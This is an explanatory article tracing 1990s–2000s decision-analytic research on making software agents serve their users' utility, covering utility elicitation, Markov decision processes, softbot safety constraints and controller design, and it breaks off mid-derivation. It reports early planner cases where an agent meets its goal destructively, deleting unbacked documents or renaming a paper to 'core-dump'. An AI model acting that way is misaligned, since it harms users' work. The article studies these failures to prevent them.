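# Making Software Agents Serve Their Users' Utility: Decision-Analytic Work from the 1990s to the Early 2000s

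## Agents, users and utility functions: the background

An autonomous agent is a computer program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. In the 1990s and early 2000s, a small group of researchers asked how to build agents that make the choices their users would want. They worked before modern machine learning, and took most of their tools from decision analysis, which helps people choose under uncertainty by putting numbers on what they believe and want. The most directly relevant work runs from Marcel Schoppers and Daniel Shapiro's *Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives*, presented at a conference in 1997 and printed in 1998, to a 2002 paper in which Shapiro and Ross Shachter worked out when an agent's objective agrees with its user's. Other groups faced the same question while building programs that scheduled meetings or offered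 help inside office software.

### A drive to the airport

*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) illustrates the difficulty on a small scale with a program that drives one simulated car among several hundred on a three-lane freeway. The program can sense its target speed, the presence and relative speed of six surrounding cars, the distance to the cars ahead and behind, and whether a lane change is safe. On each cycle it picks one of six actions: speed up by two miles per hour, slow down by two, hold its speed, move a lane left, move a lane right, or brake hard enough to avoid the car in front.

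Suppose a passenger uses this program to get to the airport. The passenger wants to catch a flight, arrive unhurt and perhaps not feel sick on the way. The program's readings include none of these things, and the simulated freeway is a closed loop with no exits and no airport. Shapiro and Gervasio gave their "airport driver" a penalty that grows as the car's speed departs from its target speed. This is a sensible stand-in as long as holding the target speed gets the passenger to the gate on time, but it leaves out comfort and near misses (a separate rule makes the car brake before an imminent collision). The passenger cannot make up for the omission by supervising, because approving every lane change would take as much attention as driving.

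*User utility* assigns each outcome a number representing how much the user wants it. The agent tries to maximise its *reward function*, which the designer has to define in terms of things the agent can sense or do.

### Turning a preference into a number

Utilities are useful because they let a person compare options whose results are uncertain. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

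EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × u(outcome)

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of these conditions is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The standard way to find the numbers is the *standard gamble*. Suppose the passenger ranks three outcomes from best to worst: catching the booked flight, catching a later flight the same day, and making no trip at all. The best gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. An interviewer then offers a choice between the later flight for certain and a gamble that gives the booked flight with probability p and no trip with probability 1 − p. The passenger takes the gamble at p = 0.99 and refuses it at p = 0.1. At some probability in between, the two options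 seem equally good. If that probability is 0.7, the later flight has utility 0.7, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The car can drive fast or steadily. Fast driving gives an 80% chance of the booked flight and a 20% chance of losing the trip, so its expected utility is 0.8. Steady driving gives a 50% chance of the booked flight and a 50% chance of the later one, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, which makes it the better choice. If the passenger had named 0.5 for the later flight in the interview, steady driving would have scored 0.75 and fast driving would have been better. The two styles tie at 0.6, so a designer who guesses this number wrongly can build a car that chooses the wrong style for this passenger even if all its probabilities are correct.

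The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by 100 and adding 20 changes the two scores to 100 and 105 but doesn't change the choice. For the same reason, nobody can tell which of two people wants something more by comparing their utilities.

Whether a person's wants fit into a single utility function is a separate question. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the preference-based approach, framed in terms of "utility" or "reward", still dominates both the theory and practice of alignment, though its own proponents admit that it has technical and philosophical difficulties.

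### Decision analysis as a profession

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, introduced the term "decision analysis". *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) dates the term to 1963. *The Foundations of Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1968) used subjective probability, a person's own degree of belief, to treat uncertainty, and utility theory to treat attitude to risk. In *Decision Analysis: An Overview*, Ralph Keeney, another founder of the discipline, called it "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex for informal common sense.

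Decision analysts were consultants as well as theorists. Howard and Matheson complain that people confuse decision analysis with decision trees, which they compare to confusing surgery with the scalpel. They write that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding and formulating the right problem and interpreting the results.

In one case in Howard and Matheson's collection, which P. A. Owen and S. B. Engle based on a real one, a company must decide whether to leave the asbestos insulation in a plant alone, repair it or replace it. The analyst interviewed the medical staff and found them unsure whether low exposures do any harm. He represented this uncertainty as two possible dose-response curves, and gave the more pessimistic one a 90% probability if research then under way failed to confirm a safe threshold. A decision tree combined these judgments with costs and possible regulations.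 Leaving the insulation alone had an expected value of $104 million and an expected 0.143 deaths per year of exposure among 2,000 workers. Repairing it had an expected value of $102.5 million and an expected 0.078 deaths. Replacing it had the lowest expected value and the fewest expected deaths.

Those figures were in different units, dollars and deaths, so the best choice depended on how much the company would pay to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a worker's death. In the analysis, leaving the insulation alone was better if that amount was below $1, and replacing it was better if the amount was $5 or more. The company's lawyers advised against writing down a dollar value for the health effects. Management chose replacement, partly because the other options carried a small chance of as many as 100 cases of lung cancer.

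Howard put the question of risk to life more directly in a thought experiment he called the black pill. Someone offers a person x dollars to swallow a pill that kills painlessly with probability p, say $1,000 for a chance of 1 in 10,000. This is a relative of the standard gamble, except that the interviewer can fix the probability and look for the payment at which the person is indifferent. To calculate that payment, Howard first asks how the person would trade yearly consumption c against remaining years of life l, and combines the two into a single measure of worth:

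w = c × (l / l̄)^η

Here l̄ is the person's expected remaining life, and η, a positive number, sets how heavily length of life counts. Howard then converts worth into utility with u(w) = −e^(−w/ρ), where ρ is the person's tolerance for risk. At the acceptable payment, taking the pill and refusing it have equal expected utility. He adds the ethical restriction that only the individual, or an agent the individual has designated, may use these methods to take risks with the individual's life.

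Most choices involve several concerns, and Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* became the standard treatment of such choices. The simplest utility function it covers scores each concern separately and adds the weighted scores, for instance u = 0.7 × punctuality + 0.3 × comfort. This sum is valid only under strong conditions. For example, if a rough ride matters much more to a passenger who is already late, a fixed weight for comfort misrepresents what that passenger wants. Several agents that researchers built later still used such weighted sums because a program can compute and adjust them easily.

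Analysts also needed a way to draw a problem so that client and computer could both work from it. Howard and Matheson developed the *influence diagram* for this purpose. In the 2005 reprint of their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, they call it a formal description that computers can process and people with little technical training can read. The usual drawing has a square for each decision, a circle for each uncertain quantity and a diamond for the value the decision-maker wants to maximise. An arrow into a circle means its probabilities depend on the item at the arrow's start, while an arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. A later textbook appendix, also titled *Influence Diagrams*, adds three rules: the diagram contains no loops, it has a single measure of value, and the decision-maker forgets nothing learned earlier.

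In the diagram for the drive to the airport, an arrow runs from a circle for the true state of the traffic to a circle for the sensor readings, and another runs from the readings to the square where the program picks an action. Traffic and action both have arrows to a circle for the passenger's safety, which has an arrow to the diamond. No arrow runs directly from the traffic to the square, because the program gets information about the traffic only through its readings. The diagram shows this before anyone has specified any probabilities.

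An analyst in the asbestos case could question the medical staff again and discover that two toxicologists remembered the same piece of research differently. A program choosing an action on every cycle can't question people this way, so its designer must settle beforehand most of what an analyst would learn by asking.

### Choosing again and again

A driving program also has to make a long series of choices, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next. Matheson (2011), in *Ronald A. Howard*, describes Howard as a pioneer of *Markov decision processes*, the mathematics for such problems, as well as of decision analysis.

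A Markov decision process, or MDP, has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A *state* describes the situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. For each state and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state, and the reward is a number assigned to that step. A simple airport driver might receive a reward of −6 for driving at 54 miles per hour when the target speed is 60.

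A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation the agent can distinguish. To compare policies, a designer adds up the rewards each can expect, usually counting later ones for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a 40-point penalty for an emergency stop ten steps ahead counts for about 14 points today. Slowing down now is therefore worth a 2-point penalty if it prevents that stop, but an agent that considered only the next reward would never slow down. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that let a program improve its policy by experiencing such rewards, without anyone telling it which action was right.

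The basic model assumes that the agent knows the current state, but the simulated car has only its readings to act on. If two situations produce the same readings, its policy chooses the same action in both (or the same probability of each action, if the policy is partly random), however different the situations are for the passenger.

### Embedded agents

Researchers of the period called controllers in this position "embedded agents". In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), Kaelbling and Rosenschein described them as "computer systems that sense and act on their environments". They modelled agent and environment as two interacting machines, each of which changes its internal state in response to signals from the other. The term covered more than robots. In *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, Leslie Kaelbling used the near-synonym "situated agent" for any system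 in continuing interaction with a changing environment, and her examples include a factory controller and a program that schedules meetings. The similar phrase "embedded agency" later came to refer to the theoretical puzzles of an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein defined exactly what such a machine can be said to know. A variable x inside the agent carries the information that p if p is true in every state of the world in which x has its current value. If a variable the designer named "lane clear" can be on while a motorcycle is in the blind spot, it does not carry the information that the lane is clear. Knowledge in this sense depends on the actual correlation between the machine and the world, which limits what any policy can respond to.

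Kaelbling and Rosenschein regarded a goal that never changes as simply a specification of the behaviour the designer wants, and thought it "somewhat superfluous" to call it the agent's own goal. Goals that change while the program runs are more useful, since they can simplify the designer's description. In this framework a goal is a proposition, true or false, and an action leads towards achieving it if the action is consistent with the goal eventually coming true. Kaelbling and Rosenschein conceded that this definition may seem too weak and that progress towards a goal is hard to formalise in general. If the car could still reach the airport after any of its six actions, the definition would not favour one over another. A utility function would, provided that somebody could state it in terms of the agent's readings.

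### Principals, employees and programs

Economists had long studied delegation as the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who has his own interests and often knows or does things the principal cannot observe. The usual remedy is an incentive. Suppose careful work costs a salesman the equivalent of $10 in effort and raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 80%. On a flat wage, he gains nothing by taking care. With a bonus of $40 per sale, taking care earns him an extra $12 on average, which is more than the effort costs him, so it is now in his interest as well as his employer's.

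Researchers still apply the model to artificial intelligence. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws on it to treat alignment as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models both the person who delegates and the AI system as maximisers of expected utility, but acknowledges that this assumption rarely holds in practice, particularly for systems based on neural networks. The assumption fits the simulated car better, because its builders wrote an explicit reward function and had the program learn to maximise it.

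Unlike the salesman, a program of that kind has no wants of its own, so its designer can simply write its objective. This seems a large advantage over the employer, who has to bargain with someone who already has an objective. But the designer has to express what the user wants in terms the program can use. A taxi driver who is asked to go gently because of a passenger's bad back understands the request from his own experience of having a body. Shapiro and Gervasio observe that people and artificial agents necessarily sense the world in different terms. The designer of the simulated car must therefore translate the same request into penalties on lane changes and changes of speed before the journey starts.

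Real products had this problem too. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Thomas Erickson recalls an Apple Computer building whose energy management system was meant to keep lights from staying on when nobody was around. At times when nobody was expected to be there, it switched them off after a certain interval. One Saturday evening it did so while a father and his six-year-old daughter were in the building. The system relied on the time of day, although the people in the building cared about whether anyone was there. Schoppers and Shapiro described the same mismatch in general terms, writing that end users want to judge a system by its safety, the opportunities it takes and its throughput, but the agent's design can use only the distinctions that its artificial perception supports.

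## Weld and Etzioni's softbots: why a goal was not enough

Most planning programs of the 1990s had no utility function. They took a true-or-false goal and looked for any sequence of actions that would make it true. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal held when the plan finished, whatever happened along the way.

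That definition does little harm while a program only stacks toy blocks. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked what would happen once such programs could do real damage. The title refers to science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In one of the paper's two scenarios, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In the other, a program told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

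### What a softbot was

The second program is a *softbot*, short for software robot, which Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) defined in *Building Softbots for UNIX* as an agent that issues commands to a software environment and interprets the feedback. Their first softbot, Rodney, worked in the Unix operating system. It used some commands to act, such as renaming a file, and others to gather information, such as listing a directory. A user could ask it to compress, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week.

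Its successor, the Internet Softbot, also used email, file transfer and online directories. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, discuss the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The softbot looks up every Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University and asks the user to choose only if there is more than one. It then has to find an address and pick a suitable document format. This is convenient because the user states what should happen and the softbot works out how to do it. But Etzioni and Weld saw the greatest danger in this ability to plan.

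### How a planner reaches a goal

A classical planner starts with a description of the initial state, a goal and a library of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards.

Suppose the user wants to print a report that is compressed. The planner works backwards, first adding an action whose effect is "the report is printed". Printing has the precondition that the report is uncompressed, so this becomes a new goal, and the planner adds the uncompress command to achieve it. It also looks for *threats*, steps that could undo a condition another step relies on. A command that compressed the report again before printing would be a threat, and the planner would move it after the printing step. If the planner can't remove a threat, or can't find an action for one of its goals, it backtracks to an earlier choice and tries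 another. The search ends when every condition in the plan has support and no threats remain.

Planners of this kind are provably *sound*: under explicit assumptions, any plan they output achieves its goal. Etzioni and Weld point out that this isn't enough, because many plans with different side effects may achieve the same goal. Deleting the documents brings disk use below 90%, and so does copying them to tape before deleting them. The goal gives the planner no reason to choose the second plan, which is longer.

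Rodney's builders had already found that a planner told to find a file named "core-dump" could do so by renaming the file paper.tex to "core-dump". If the next step was to delete core-dump, the user would lose the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore introduced a separate kind of goal that the planner had to achieve by looking for something without changing it. They also added a "hands-off" constraint that could, for instance, stop Rodney from deleting any files.

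Users had similar worries. Kautz, Selman and colleagues built programs at AT&T Bell Laboratories that arranged meetings for visitors. In *An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents* (1994), they reported that people generally objected to letting a program automatically delete any of their incoming mail.

### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni's first device, *dont-disturb*, names a condition that the agent must never make false. The following constraint protects files that have no backup:

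dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f can be anything, so the agent must preserve the fact, for every f, that f is either on tape or still a file. Deleting a file that has a tape copy keeps the "on tape" condition true, but deleting one without a copy leaves neither condition true.

To define this exactly, let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. Let Cθ be the condition C applied to particular objects, such as paper.tex. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every action and every such set of objects,

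if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where W ⊨ C means that C holds in W. The agent is answerable only for new violations. If a constraint protects all of Gore's files from other readers and one of them is already readable at the start, the agent may leave that file as it is, but it must not expose any others. For this reason dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

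The second device, *restore*, applies only at the end of the plan and gives way to the user's goal G. If Wₙ is the final state, the requirement is

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

Under restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may uncompress the report to print it but must then compress it again. If the user asked for an uncompressed report, the goal rules out compression and the constraint no longer applies. Weld and Etzioni thus rank dont-disturb constraints above the user's orders and restore constraints below them. A softbot should refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying unarchived documents, but it should carry out an order that requires leaving a file uncompressed.

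### Detecting a violation and repairing the plan

The planner tests each action before adding it. It compares every effect of the action with every constraint and works out the circumstances in which the effect would break the constraint. Suppose it is considering `rm paper.tex`, the Unix command that deletes the file. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file. The constraint requires paper.tex to be on tape or still a file, so the deletion breaks it exactly when paper.tex is not on tape, and the test returns that condition. The planner then has four possible repairs:

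1. *Disavow* the effect, if it was already true in the initial state. This doesn't work here, because paper.tex exists at the start.
2. *Confront* the effect, if it happens only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false when the action runs. A copy command that overwrites a file only when the new name is already taken would allow this repair, because the planner could arrange for an unused name. The `rm` command deletes unconditionally, so this repair fails too.
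3. *Evade* the violation by making the condition that the test returned false. The planner adds the goal of having paper.tex on tape and looks for an action that achieves it.
4. *Refuse* the action, backtrack and look for another way to free space.

The planner must therefore either archive the paper before deleting it or leave it alone.

Restore constraints need a second phase of planning. The planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness. It then applies the same test to each action in that plan and adds a clean-up goal for each condition the actions have upset. If it can't achieve one of these goals, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next. Clean-up actions can make a mess of their own, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner tests them as well. The method can still leave an avoidable mess, because the second phase doesn't reconsider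 the actions chosen in the first. If two actions would achieve the goal, the first phase may choose the one whose mess can't be cleaned up. Weld and Etzioni hadn't met this problem in the cases they investigated, where most actions were reversible.

The test takes little computation, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. The change in total search time is harder to predict, because refusing actions leaves the planner fewer plans to examine but can also force it to search much deeper for a safe one, or even to search forever.

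Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result and a description that lists all its effects. These assumptions didn't hold for softbots. Etzioni and colleagues had described any agent's model of Unix as necessarily incomplete and often out of date, since other users continually log in, rename files and delete them. If the description of a command leaves out an effect, the test can't detect any harm that effect causes. In their companion article, Etzioni and Weld called the safety ideas preliminary and "as yet unimplemented", so the case for them rests on the definitions and the analysis of running time, not on trials with users.

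### What a goal implies about preferences

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function over states of the world. They objected on computational grounds, because this turns planning into optimisation. Instead of stopping at the first plan that works, a planner looking for the best one may, in the worst case, have to examine every plan. They accepted that constraints express less than utilities, but preferred constraints because they fit more easily into standard planning algorithms. They left open how to make an agent thrifty, since using as little as possible of a resource also requires finding the best plan. They didn't argue that a utility function would misrepresent harm, and they ended by asking whether agents could handle trade-offs without "expensive decision theoretic techniques".

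Three years earlier, Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, had approached the matter from the other side. They took preferences as fundamental and asked what having a goal implies about them. Split each outcome into two parts: whether the goal γ holds, and everything else, r. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, r) ≿ (¬γ, r) for every r

where ≿ means "is at least as good as", and the comparison applies wherever both combinations are possible. In words, the agent would sooner have the goal true than false, other things being equal.

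In the disk example, the user prefers a disk that is 89% full to one that is 95% full if the same files exist in both cases. Deleting paper.tex changes both how full the disk is and which files exist, so other things are no longer equal and the goal doesn't determine which outcome is better. Wellman and Doyle's example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, because getting them may take too long or the monkey may slip on a peel. Achieving a goal therefore need not raise expected utility.

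Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how the designer describes the situation. Someone who prefers to wear a raincoat only when out in the rain doesn't have "wear a raincoat" as a goal when the situation is described in the ordinary way. Wellman and Doyle suggest "I am dry" as a deeper expression of the preference. "Disk use below 90%" may well be a similar case, since the user presumably wants room for new work and has picked a figure that a program can check.

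Wellman and Doyle still saw a use for goals. A planner can use a goal to determine which features of the world to work on and when to stop, whereas straightforward ways of maximising expected utility seemed to them to require a great deal of computation.

### Keeping goals but scoring them

Haddawy and Hanks looked for a middle ground. They had shown in earlier work that maximising the probability of reaching a goal is guaranteed to maximise expected utility only if utility has two levels, one for every success and one for every failure. A goal-only planner therefore acts as if its user didn't care how a success came about or how close a failure came to success.

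Their replacement keeps the list of goals but scores each one, along with the use of resources such as time, fuel and money. In its simplest form, the utility of a complete course of events c is the familiar weighted sum

U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + k_R U_R(c)

where Uᵢ measures how far c satisfies goal i, U_R measures how well it conserves resources, and the weights k add up to 1. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one thing the user would give up for another. Scores can be partial. If the goal is to have block B on top of a red block, having it on a block of another colour might score 0.7. If a truck is useless unless it is both loaded and fuelled, the designer treats the two conditions as a single goal that scores 0 until both hold.

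Partial scores let a planner compare two plans that both fall short of the goal. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse by a deadline, and neither of two plans delivers more than two tons. A goal-only planner would count both as failures. Their utility function gives the plans expected utilities of about 0.970 and 0.961, with the higher score going to the plan more likely to make its whole delivery by the deadline.

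Haddawy and Hanks also had a partial answer to the worry about computation. PYRRHUS, a planner that Mike Williamson and Hanks built, calculates the highest utility that any completion of an unfinished plan could reach, and discards the unfinished plan if it has already found a better one. Williamson and Hanks tested it on 13 cargo-delivery problems. When the deadline was so early that every plan missed it, finding the best plan was easier than finding any plan that reached the goal in the classical version of the problem, but it was harder when the deadline was late. PYRRHUS treated the results of actions as certain, but a second planner, DRIPS, could handle uncertainty. On a tomato-delivery problem with 41 possible plans, DRIPS found the best one after calculating the expected utility of 12, and in a medical problem with over 6,000 plans it avoided evaluating 89% of them. Haddawy and Hanks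 called this evidence preliminary, and it came from the planners' own developers, but it does show that the worst case Weld and Etzioni feared isn't inevitable when the utility function has enough structure.

### One full disk, three planners

An example with invented numbers shows how much the approaches can differ. A 1,000-megabyte disk is 95% full, and the user has asked a softbot to bring it below 90%. The softbot can delete a 60-megabyte project folder that has no backup, which brings the disk to 89%. It can copy the folder to tape and then delete it, which takes an hour, but the tape drive fails one time in ten, and the softbot then leaves the folder where it is. Or it can compress old mail, which takes a few minutes but frees only 40 megabytes and leaves the disk at 91%.

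Suppose the user gives weights of 0.3 to disk space, 0.6 to keeping the files and 0.1 to saving time. Disk space scores 1 when the disk is less than 90% full, 0.8 at 91% and 0 at 95%.

| Plan | Chance of reaching the goal | Expected disk score | Files score | Time score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Copy to tape, then delete | 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
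| Compress old mail | 0% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

A planner that maximises the chance of reaching the goal deletes the folder. One that maximises expected utility compresses the mail, even though this is certain to miss the goal, because 91% is nearly as good to this user and compression has almost no downside. Weld and Etzioni's planner, with the dont-disturb constraint from above, can't delete the folder outright and rejects compression because 91% isn't below 90%. It uses the tape drive instead, on the assumption that the drive will work.

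Other users would choose differently. A user whose mail program stops accepting messages above 90% might give a disk at 91% a score of zero, which would lower compression's score to 0.69. Copying to tape would then be best, as it is whenever 91% scores less than 0.6. Or suppose the folder holds temporary output that a program could regenerate in a minute. The user might give the files a weight of only 0.05 and split the rest three to one between disk space and time, as before. Deletion then scores 0.95, compression 0.83 and tape 0.69. The planner with the constraint still takes an hour to copy the files to tape, unless somebody has written an exception for temporary files.

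### Limits and trade-offs

The constraint has an advantage in this example because the user can write it in one line, without numbers, and it protects unarchived files in every later task. The utility function protects the project folder only if the weight on the files is high enough. With the original scores, and the remaining weight again split three to one between disk space and time, deletion becomes the best plan when the weight on the files is below about 0.15. If the designer badly underestimates that weight, the softbot will delete the user's work.

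The same strictness makes constraints a poor guide when they cannot all be met. A dont-disturb constraint treats losing one file and losing a thousand as equal violations, so if every available plan violates it, the agent cannot pick the least bad one. Uncertainty makes this worse. Almost any command has a tiny chance of damaging a file, so a constraint that allowed no risk would stop the softbot from doing anything useful. Somebody would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the kind of trade-off that utilities express. Weld and Etzioni didn't face this decision because they assumed that every action has a predictable result.

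A utility function can settle such trade-offs, but the user has to supply the numbers. Even the small disk example needed three weights, plus scores for a disk at 91% and for a few minutes' delay. Haddawy and Hanks admitted that asking for preferences over every possible gamble would be "a daunting task", and assumed that preferences about different goals are largely independent to reduce the number of questions. For many household and office jobs, answering even those questions could take longer than doing the job by hand. A designer can reduce the burden by using strict limits for a few serious harms and utilities for the remaining choices. Shapiro's later driving programs divided the work in a similar way, using a reward function to choose among a set of legal actions fixed by hand.

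## Schoppers and Shapiro: designing a controller around the user's objectives

Schoppers and Shapiro proposed to judge a controller by an objective stated in the user's terms, including terms that the controller can't perceive, and to calculate which part of its behaviour was most worth improving. Haddawy and Hanks's planners, by contrast, scored plans only on facts that the planner represented, such as how many tons of tomatoes reached the warehouse. Schoppers had already worked for a decade on robots that must react to events their programmers can't foresee.

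### Universal plans

A classical planner's fixed sequence of actions becomes useless if something knocks a tool out of the robot's hand halfway through. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, gave the planner only a goal and had it work out a reaction for each situation it could anticipate. For the goal of having a tool in its rack, such a plan might consist of five rules:

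1. If the tool is in the rack, do nothing.
2. If the robot is holding the tool at the rack, let go.
3. If the robot is holding the tool somewhere else, move towards the rack.
4. If the tool is within reach, grasp it.
5. Otherwise, move towards the tool.

The robot repeatedly runs through the list and follows the first rule that applies. If the tool slips away on the way to the rack, the robot switches to rule 4 or 5 without any new planning, and if somebody hands it the tool, it goes straight to rule 3. A later paper, *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, defines a universal plan as a function from states to actions, which makes it a kind of policy.

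Schoppers's planner could derive such rules automatically from descriptions of what each action does. In his thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) noted that in most situations a robot could find something to do even before any planning, though its reaction might come too late or be seriously wrong. He compared this to "muddling along" and regarded the rules that the planner added as advice.

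The main objection concerned size. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world allow more than a million situations, and each further fact doubles the number. Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that a table of reactions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, so an agent has to do some of its thinking while it acts. In his reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) described stored reactions as a trade of memory for speed. He thought either extreme was undesirable but defended using more memory.

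Schoppers (1994) later made his own estimates in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, where a world of N toy blocks has roughly N^N states but his universal plans for it grew only as N³. With ten blocks, that means ten billion states but a plan size in the thousands. He attributed the slower growth to variables, which let one rule, such as "pick up whatever is on top of the block you need", cover many states.

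That dispute was about how many reactions an agent can store. When storage is limited, the designer also has to decide which reactions are worth storing. A true-or-false goal is little help here, because it doesn't include how bad each failure is or how often each situation arises.

### A robot for helping astronauts

Schoppers ran into this problem in work for NASA. *An Intelligent Robot for Helping Astronauts* (Erickson, Grimm and Pendleton, 1994) described a prototype free-flying robot called the Extravehicular Activity Helper/Retriever (EVAHR). It was meant to fetch and hold tools for astronauts outside a space station, and to retrieve equipment, and even crew members, that had drifted away.

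The robot needed intelligent planning, which takes an unpredictable amount of time, as well as reactions that always arrive on time. Schoppers (1994), in *A Software Architecture for Hard Real-Time Execution of Automatically Synthesized Plans*, proposed separating the two. A slower program would simulate several possible futures, collect the right reactions and load them into a small, fast program with guaranteed timing. While the fast program kept the robot safe, the slower one could prepare the next fast program. Schoppers had designed this in detail but had not yet implemented it.

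Schoppers required every fast program to be *closed-loop stable*, meaning that it brings the system to one of a set of goal states in finite time and keeps it there if nothing interferes. The program should also be *robust*, meaning that it does so despite disturbances. But disturbances might put the robot in more states than its computers could store reactions for. He wrote that the best a designer could do was to include the "important" disturbances in the model, along with their likelihood, outcome and severity, so that the planning program could decide which to prepare for. He gave no formula for combining these three properties into a measure of importance.

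Schoppers and Shapiro presented their paper at a workshop in Providence, Rhode Island, in July 1997. NASA partly funded the work. Their method measures how much each transition between states matters to the user.

### An objective outside the agent

Schoppers and Shapiro treated controller design as an optimisation problem, in which the designer looks for the controller that does best on the user's objective. The controller operates in a system that moves between distinct states partly at random, and its actions affect the probabilities of those moves. They presented this approach as a way to get users to accept such systems.

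The method requires two descriptions of the same world. The designer's model includes whatever the user cares about, such as whether the robot is blocking the astronauts' way back to the airlock. The agent's description, which the controller acts on, includes only what the agent's sensors can distinguish. The designer evaluates the controller with the designer's model, so a fact can count in the evaluation even if the robot has no sensor for it.

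Schoppers and Shapiro summarised the calculation as a sensitivity analysis that gives "the gradient of a time-averaging objective function" with respect to the transitions the agent influences. A gradient is a list of slopes, each showing how fast the objective rises or falls as the designer changes one quantity. They mention no application or measured results in the summary. The following is a standard reconstruction of the calculation from the theory of Markov chains, for which they cite a chapter of David Luenberger's 1979 textbook *Introduction to Dynamic Systems*. The examples are invented.

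### The long-run average

Once the designer fixes the agent's policy, a Markov decision process has no choices left in it, and agent and environment together form a *Markov chain*, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The probability of moving from state i to state j in one step is

P(i, j) = Σₐ c(a | o(i)) × T(j | i, a)

Here o(i) is the agent's sensor reading in state i, c(a | o(i)) is the probability that the policy picks action a given that reading, and T(j | i, a) is the probability that taking action a in state i leads to state j. The designer can change c but usually not T.

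Next the designer works out how much time the system spends in each state. The *stationary distribution* π gives these shares. It satisfies

π(j) = Σᵢ π(i) P(i, j), with Σᵢ π(i) = 1

The first equation means that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. If the system can reach every state from every other, exactly one set of shares satisfies both equations, and in the long run the fraction of time the system spends in each state approaches that state's share, regardless of where it started.

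The user then gives each state a value v(i), and the designer's objective is the long-run average

J = Σᵢ π(i) v(i)

A robot that spends 90% of its time in states worth 1 and 10% in states worth 0.5 scores 0.95. The numbers v(i) can reflect safety, throughput or anything else in the designer's model.

### Which change helps most

To find the gradient, the designer needs to know how good each state is as a place to be, taking into account where it tends to lead. Let h(i) be the head start that state i gives, meaning how far the total value collected from i onwards exceeds what an average stretch of operation of the same length would bring. It satisfies

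h(i) = v(i) − J + Σⱼ P(i, j) h(j)

A state's head start is how much the present step exceeds the average, plus the expected head start of the next state. Only differences between head starts matter, so the designer can set any one of them to zero and solve for the rest.

Now suppose that a redesign changes the transition probabilities from P to P′, the time shares from π to π′ and the average from J to J′. Averaging both sides of the last equation with the new shares as weights gives

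Σᵢ π′(i) h(i) = J′ − J + Σᵢ π′(i) Σⱼ P(i, j) h(j)

Because π′ is stationary under P′, the left-hand side also equals Σᵢ π′(i) Σⱼ P′(i, j) h(j). Substituting this and rearranging gives

J′ − J = Σᵢ π′(i) Σⱼ [P′(i, j) − P(i, j)] h(j)

This equation is exact. For a small change, the new shares are nearly the same as the old ones, so the designer can use π in place of π′. If the redesign shifts a small amount of probability ε from destination j to destination k whenever the system is in state i, then

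change in J ≈ ε × π(i) × [h(k) − h(j)]

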